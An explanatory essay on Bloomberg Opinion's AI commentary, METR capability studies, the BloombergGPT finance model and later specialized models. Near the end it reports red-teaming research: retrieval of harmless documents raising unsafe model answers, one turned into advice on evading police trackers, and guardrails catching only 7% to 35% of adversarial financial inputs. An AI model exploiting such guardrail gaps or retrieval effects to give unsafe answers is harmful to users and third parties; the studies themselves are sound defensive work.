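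Olson begins by observing that people who spread the most viral claims about AI are likely to benefit most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said it would automate most or all professional tasks within 18 months, or by August 2027. Olson went further in April 2026, calling fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. In 2023, Altman talked about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. By 2026, she wrote, he and his peers had found a new threat in job losses.

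She is right about the incentive. Employers are much more likely to buy software if the company selling it persuades them it can replace staff. That gives readers a reason to check the company's prediction, but the prediction may still be right. Self-interest also can't explain all the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and spoke publicly about the dangers, and Yudkowsky was making his argument long before ChatGPT was released.

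Olson then argues that markets trade on "vibes and anecdotes". In late 2025, shares in Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell because investors feared an AI bubble. In early February 2026, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its office assistant, including one for legal tasks, and investors sold software and finance stocks because they feared AI would replace those companies' products. Olson presents this as whiplash, but both fears could be justified. AI could ruin a software company and still earn too little to pay for its data centers. Share prices also reflect profits expected years ahead, so flat productivity statistics today don't show that investors were wrong.

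Finally, she argued that the measured effects were small. National productivity was within its historical range, and the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the broader labor market since ChatGPT's launch. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they had put to use. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced 700 customer service staff with AI, then had to rehire people when quality fell. The survey and the Klarna example complicate her case a little, since people lost jobs because of hype about AI, even if the technology wasn't ready.

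Olson's older concern is corporate control of AI. Her 2024 book *Supremacy* follows Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who both wanted to build powerful AI for humanity's benefit and came to depend on Microsoft and Google for money and computers. She returned to the subject in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), writing that OpenAI's new nonprofit directors were increasing the pressure on the company to deliver returns for investors. This concern is in some tension with her skepticism about hype, because who controls AI matters more if the technology turns out to be as powerful as its makers claim.

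### What later evidence did to Olson's case

Olson asked readers to value evidence over testimony and recommended studies by METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI models, so METR's later work is a fair test of her column. She had cited its trial of 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to the blogger Dubach, the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. This gap between perception and measurement is a good reason to distrust stories like Shumer's of leaving his laptop and returning to finished code.

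But the trial used tools from February to June 2025. Five days after Olson's column ran in TribLive, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which it had started in August 2025.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original group of 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
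| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish a speedup. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The 19% slowdown was a sound result about early 2025, but it was already a poor guide to the tools that caused the panic in February 2026.

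Tests of the models themselves point to much faster change. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

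The same report, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), also gives Olson's view some support. It reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

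Earlier in November, METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers.

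Olson's claim about the labor market has held up better. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In August, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. That is far less than the half of all entry-level jobs that Amodei talked about, and AI may not be the only cause. But the gap is among the young workers he was referring to, and an average for the whole labor market can easily hide it.

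In *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (November 2026), Olson argued that people had not taken to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just produce text. Agents ordered 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of companies' agent deployments were producing a "robust" return. Olson estimated that use of agents would have to grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the spending on data centers.

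This is all consistent with METR's results, which measure what a model can do when someone gives it a task. Uber's figure shows how rarely its customers give AI one. But ordering a taxi by hand takes seconds, so the figure is weak evidence of the value of an agent that can do a day's programming. Olson's February column concluded that AI's impact would be "uneven, gradual and impossible to predict". The evidence supports "uneven". "Gradual" still describes the job figures but not the models' progress, and predicting a gradual impact seems to contradict calling it impossible to predict.

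### Cowen's case against a pause

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also based his argument on unpredictability, but he expected AI to transform society. In late March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Days later, Cowen argued in a Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), that a slowdown would politicize the technology, harm national security and drive talent away from American companies. He wrote that even a voluntary pause would attract Congress's attention, and that it might never end because nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume.

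He made the philosophical part of his argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press republished it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term results of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He therefore thought the right response to predictions of extinction was "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also argued that standing still isn't an option, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway. He thought China would build the systems if America waited, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation.

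The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile alien starship approaching, nobody would find the radical uncertainty reassuring. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want wouldn't reduce the danger to 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

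History doesn't settle the matter either. A hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, while Alexander counted about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen had not given. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen would say only that it was a "distant possibility".

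Alexander's reply shows that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't by itself justify a pause. Supporters must also argue that a delay, unlike extinction, can be reversed. If Alexander's figure is right, a pause that removed one hundredth of the risk would cut the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which would be worth a great deal of lost growth. Cowen's best answers are the practical ones from his Bloomberg column. If a pause became a permanent ban, or if China kept going, it might do a lot of harm and remove no risk. Some people who feared AI most also doubted that six months would help. Mowshowitz reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought the proposed pause was far too short.

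Cowen's forecasts are hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. He expected AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, which is the kind of long-term prediction he said no one could make. He was more candid in a later column, which ran in the Star Tribune after Hinton left Google. He called the debate largely a matter of prior beliefs and listed his own, including that decentralized societies are robust and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into doom. He also asked for a proper cost-benefit analysis that included AI's potential to cure diseases and reduce other existential risks. That request is reasonable, but such an analysis requires estimating the probability of disaster, which he had declined to do.

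Cowen left Bloomberg Opinion after about eight years, announcing in 2025 that he was joining The Free Press. His columns on the pause therefore show what Bloomberg published in 2023, not who its columnists are now.

### The editorial board and the rivalry with China

Bloomberg's editorial board rejected the pause three days after Cowen did. One syndicated copy of its editorial, *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023), carries the byline "Bloomberg News", so readers could mistake it for reporting. The text is labeled Bloomberg Opinion, however, and Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) correctly credits the editors.

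The board was less worried than Cowen about the pause itself. It thought six months would do little to halt AI and could even help if it drew attention to safety. It objected to the letter's wider demands for new regulators, an auditing and certification system, and proof that a powerful system's effects would be positive before anyone built it. The board called this "a formula for outright stagnation", since nobody can be sure of those effects in advance. It preferred to rely on existing liability and consumer-protection law, with government money for research into AI risks, published best practices and transparency from companies.

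The editors are therefore close to Cowen on regulation, though they were more willing to make predictions and suggested that AI might add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. They differ more from Olson. The editors wrote that companies have "every incentive" to make their products safe, while *Supremacy* is largely about commercial pressure overcoming the safeguards that founders had promised. OpenAI's board crisis, seven months after the editorial, supports Olson's view, since the nonprofit's directors had to reverse their decision within a week.

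The editors and Cowen both wanted to preserve America's lead, and Cowen had ruled out cooperation with its rivals. Catherine Thorbecke, who covers technology in Asia for Bloomberg Opinion, described a change in her December 2026 column "The AI arms race has a new front". After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Olson's suspicion that alarm is a sales pitch doesn't apply easily to two governments competing to lead in AI. Cowen dismissed talks too quickly, but Trump gave no details, and a general promise of human control doesn't require either country to slow down.

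## BloombergGPT, the language model Bloomberg built for finance

In late March 2023, as the open letter calling for a pause was circulating, a team at Bloomberg announced a large language model, a program trained to predict text that can then answer questions and do other language tasks. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *BloombergGPT* that most of the company's language software does financial jobs, such as picking out company names in a news story or judging whether the story is good for investors. General models can get these jobs wrong. For example, a headline announcing 10,000 job cuts reads as bad news, but it may raise the employer's share price.

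In science and medicine, small models trained only on specialist text had beaten larger general ones on specialist tasks. Bloomberg also needed its model to handle ordinary language, so it trained the model on a roughly equal mix of financial and general text. It then tested whether the model would beat general models on financial tasks without doing worse on others.

### Data, size and computation

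To train BloombergGPT, Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English financial text, dated from March 2007 to July 2022. It added 345 billion tokens from public collections of web pages, books, computer code and Wikipedia.

Most of the financial half of the training data came from outside Bloomberg, whose main contribution was its long experience in finding and cleaning other people's documents. Web pages from sites that Bloomberg had chosen for their financial content made up 298 billion tokens, or 82% of that half. News, mostly from other outlets, supplied 38 billion, company filings 14 billion and press releases 9 billion. Bloomberg's own written journalism and analysis came to 5 billion, less than 1% of all the training data.

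The model has 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and takes most of its design from BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion. Bloomberg rented 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips from Amazon and trained the final version for about 53 days. It stopped after 569 billion tokens, or about 11 per parameter, having used about 80% of the text it had prepared.

The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.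 It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, using the same amount of computation.

At 20 tokens per parameter, BloombergGPT needed about a trillion tokens, but Wu and colleagues had 709 billion. They knew this was too few, because by their own calculation from DeepMind's data they needed at least 1.1 trillion. They could have added more general text, but they did not want finance to fall below half of the total. They could also have built a smaller model. With the same computation and 20 tokens per parameter, it would have had about 38 billion parameters and needed about 760 billion tokens, slightly more than they had.

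The shortfall is a little smaller than it looks, because Bloomberg's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can treat a common phrase as a single token. The tokenizers of three comparable models would have produced 11% to 18% more tokens from the same text, which would put the ratio at 12 or 13. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 is best only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers now go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

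A standard estimate of the computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. For BloombergGPT, that gives:

6 × (50.6 × 10⁹) × (569 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

Wu and colleagues report 2.36 × 10²³ operations, about 37% more. Most of the difference arises because the chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. This adds about two operations per parameter per token, which brings the estimate to 8 × parameters × tokens, or 2.3 × 10²³.

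*FinGPT* (2023), which presented an open alternative, put the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million for 650,000 chip-hours. The chip-hour figure matches the 53-day run but leaves out the failed attempts before it. Bloomberg had budgeted 1.3 million chip-hours in all.

### The failed runs

Wu and colleagues published an unusually frank log of those attempts. In the first, they trained the model on the financial text in date order so that newer facts would replace older ones. The model had almost stopped improving within about a week, so they shuffled the data. In the second, the corrections that training made to the model began to grow after about four and a half days, and its errors jumped at the same points. Four fixes failed. While looking for the cause, the team also found a bug that had been wrongly pushing some parameters toward zero.

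They started again with eleven changes, most of them cautious. The new run went smoothly for 42 days, but they could not tell which change had worked because they had made them all at once. Then the error on unseen text stopped falling. They tried smaller corrections and other adjustments, which helped little, and ended the training with their budget nearly spent.

### Bloomberg's own tests

Bloomberg compared its model with the open models GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM. The table gives average scores out of 100. Some are accuracy scores and others are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

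| Tests | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public financial tasks (5) | 62.5 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal: sentiment (5) | 62.5 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Internal: finding names (7) | 62.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Internal: matching companies to stock tickers (7) | 64.8 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| General: BIG-bench Hard, difficult reasoning (23) | 42.0 | 40.3 | 39.6 | 44.9 |
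| General: MMLU, exam questions (57 subjects) | 39.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| General: reading comprehension (6) | 61.2 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 49.4 |

The largest gaps are in the internal sentiment tests. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the general models scored between 14 and 21. But the task was to choose between positive, negative and neutral, and random guessing would usually score above 21. The general models probably kept choosing the same wrong label. Bloomberg gave every model five worked examples but no description of the task, and a clearer instruction might have helped the general models. Bloomberg also acknowledged that its training data probably included the test texts, though without the answers.

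These results don't isolate the effect of financial text, because Bloomberg did not train a second model of the same size without it. Training BloombergGPT also took more computation than training GPT-NeoX or OPT. Its lead on general reading comprehension, 11 points over the next model, was larger than its 8-point lead on the public financial tasks, so it may have been a better model overall. Wu and colleagues credit their dataset first, tokenizer second and up-to-date architecture third, but they ran no experiment that could establish that order.

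Bloomberg tested all four models on financial documents dated after BloombergGPT's training data, and BloombergGPT predicted their wording best. This is more direct evidence that the model learned something from the financial text. Its lead was largest on company filings, which are rare in public training collections.

Outsiders can rerun the three open models on the public tests, but not BloombergGPT. Bloomberg kept the model private because the company's main business is selling access to data, and people can extract training text from a model's parameters. The internal tests are also private, so nobody outside the company can check the results where BloombergGPT's lead was largest.

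### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Within months, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan had tested OpenAI's general models on the same five public tasks (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*). They could not run BloombergGPT, so they copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper. They also listed results for small models that each specialized in one task.

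| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

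GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Bloomberg's model kept its lead in finding names, and it beat ChatGPT, though not GPT-4, on headlines. The headline scores are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a version of the data with six categories and Bloomberg used one with nine.

The result on names is weak evidence that training on financial data helps. GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half the size of BloombergGPT, scored slightly higher on the same test. The test also has only 98 sentences, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

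The differences in method favored BloombergGPT on the earnings questions, which come in conversations of several linked questions. Bloomberg gave its model the correct answers to earlier questions in the conversation, while Li and colleagues gave each model its own earlier answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 still scored 33 points higher than BloombergGPT. ChatGPT's mistakes could be basic. It once added $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million and got $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too much.

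This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data either. OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions, Bloomberg had not yet done so with its own, and GPT-4 was probably much larger. But a bank choosing a tool in 2023 did not need to know why GPT-4 was better at most of these jobs. For headlines and names, small single-task models were better than GPT-4.

### Specialized models since then

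Many developers of financial models now start with a general model and continue training it on financial text, which costs far less than training one from scratch. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes continued training of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings, about 1/900 of the amount of financial text Bloomberg used. The models became better at predicting filings and no worse at predicting general text. These results cover only prediction, but *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) reports gains on financial tasks, with no loss of general ability, for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

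*FEVO* (2025) comes closer to the experiment Bloomberg left out. Its developers trained one 32-billion-parameter model on extra financial text before teaching it to reason, and gave another only the reasoning training. The first did better on financial tests and beat GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on most of them. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports a similar advantage over general reasoning models such as Qwen3. In both cases the developers chose the tests and had an interest in the result, and the general models now have stronger successors.

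Other comparisons favor the general models. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment philosophies, concludes that financial training brings large gains on simple tasks such as sentiment analysis but does not close the gap with the leading general models on complex reasoning. In its pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat smaller finance models on the harder levels. It also wrongly credits BloombergGPT with showing that general models match or exceed specialized ones on such tasks, when Bloomberg's paper argued nearly the opposite. *FinChain* (2025) tested step-by-step reasoning in twelve areas of finance and found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other leading models were fairly consistent across them, while the finance-tuned models were uneven.

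Bloomberg's conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training on financial text improves a model of a given size at financial tasks, and mixing in general text avoids most of the loss in general ability. These findings do not imply that a company should train its own model from scratch, or that the result will beat a much stronger general model.

### The Terminal, safety research and news summaries

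On 23 February 2026 Bloomberg introduced a test version of ASKB, a conversational AI for the Terminal, according to Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026). Users ask questions in ordinary language, and ASKB searches Bloomberg's datasets, news, research and analytics together, according to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*. It can also show the formulas behind its answers in Bloomberg's query language. Wu and colleagues had demonstrated the same kind of translation into Bloomberg's query language in 2023, turning "Tesla price" into a working query.

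Looking facts up avoids a weakness of the earlier model, whose knowledge ended with its training data. In one example from the 2023 paper, BloombergGPT correctly names the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the month the paper appeared. Looking facts up also makes better use of Bloomberg's private data. Since April 2026, ASKB users have been able to query consumer-spending records from a company Bloomberg bought in 2020, according to A-Team Insight. Rivals can't easily copy those records, whereas the chat interface is becoming "a bare minimum" in trading technology, according to people quoted in WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg Terminal’s agentic play shows rapid change in trading tech*.

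But retrieval has its own risks, which Bloomberg's researchers had studied before the launch. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraphs markedly changed how eight models behaved, mostly for the worse. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and most of the unsafe answers came when the paragraphs themselves were harmless. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up best. The questions were not specifically about finance, so the study does not measure how often a product like ASKB would give unsafe answers.

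A second group, including three of BloombergGPT's authors, focused on finance. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out 14 categories of risk, some of them specific to the industry, such as recommending a trade, leaking non-public information or suggesting a way to manipulate a price. The group then tested four guardrails, programs that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, on 10,400 inputs that testers had written to draw unwanted responses from financial AI systems.

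With their standard settings, the guardrails caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs. This is partly unsurprising, since their developers had not designed them for rules on investment advice, but they also did poorly on violence, weapons and other subjects they were supposed to cover. When Gehrmann and colleagues added the financial categories to the instructions, the best guardrail caught 35%, but it also flagged a third of ordinary business questions, which would make it useless at a trading desk. An and colleagues had used a related guardrail, Llama Guard 2, to judge their models' answers. If it misses as much as these did, An and colleagues' figures for unsafe answers are too low.

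Bloomberg's newsroom had meanwhile run into simpler errors. In January 2025 it began putting three-bullet AI-written summaries at the top of articles. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to New York Times findings reported in Roush (2025), *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. One of these summaries was for a scoop about Donald Trump's tariffs on cars. The article correctly said he would announce them as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs.

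Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, according to Best of AI's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025). A 1% failure rate would mean 36 bad summaries in every 3,600, and corrections cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The company also said its subject experts evaluate the summaries to improve the model, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*. That may improve later summaries, but it does not help a trader who has already acted on the wrong date.
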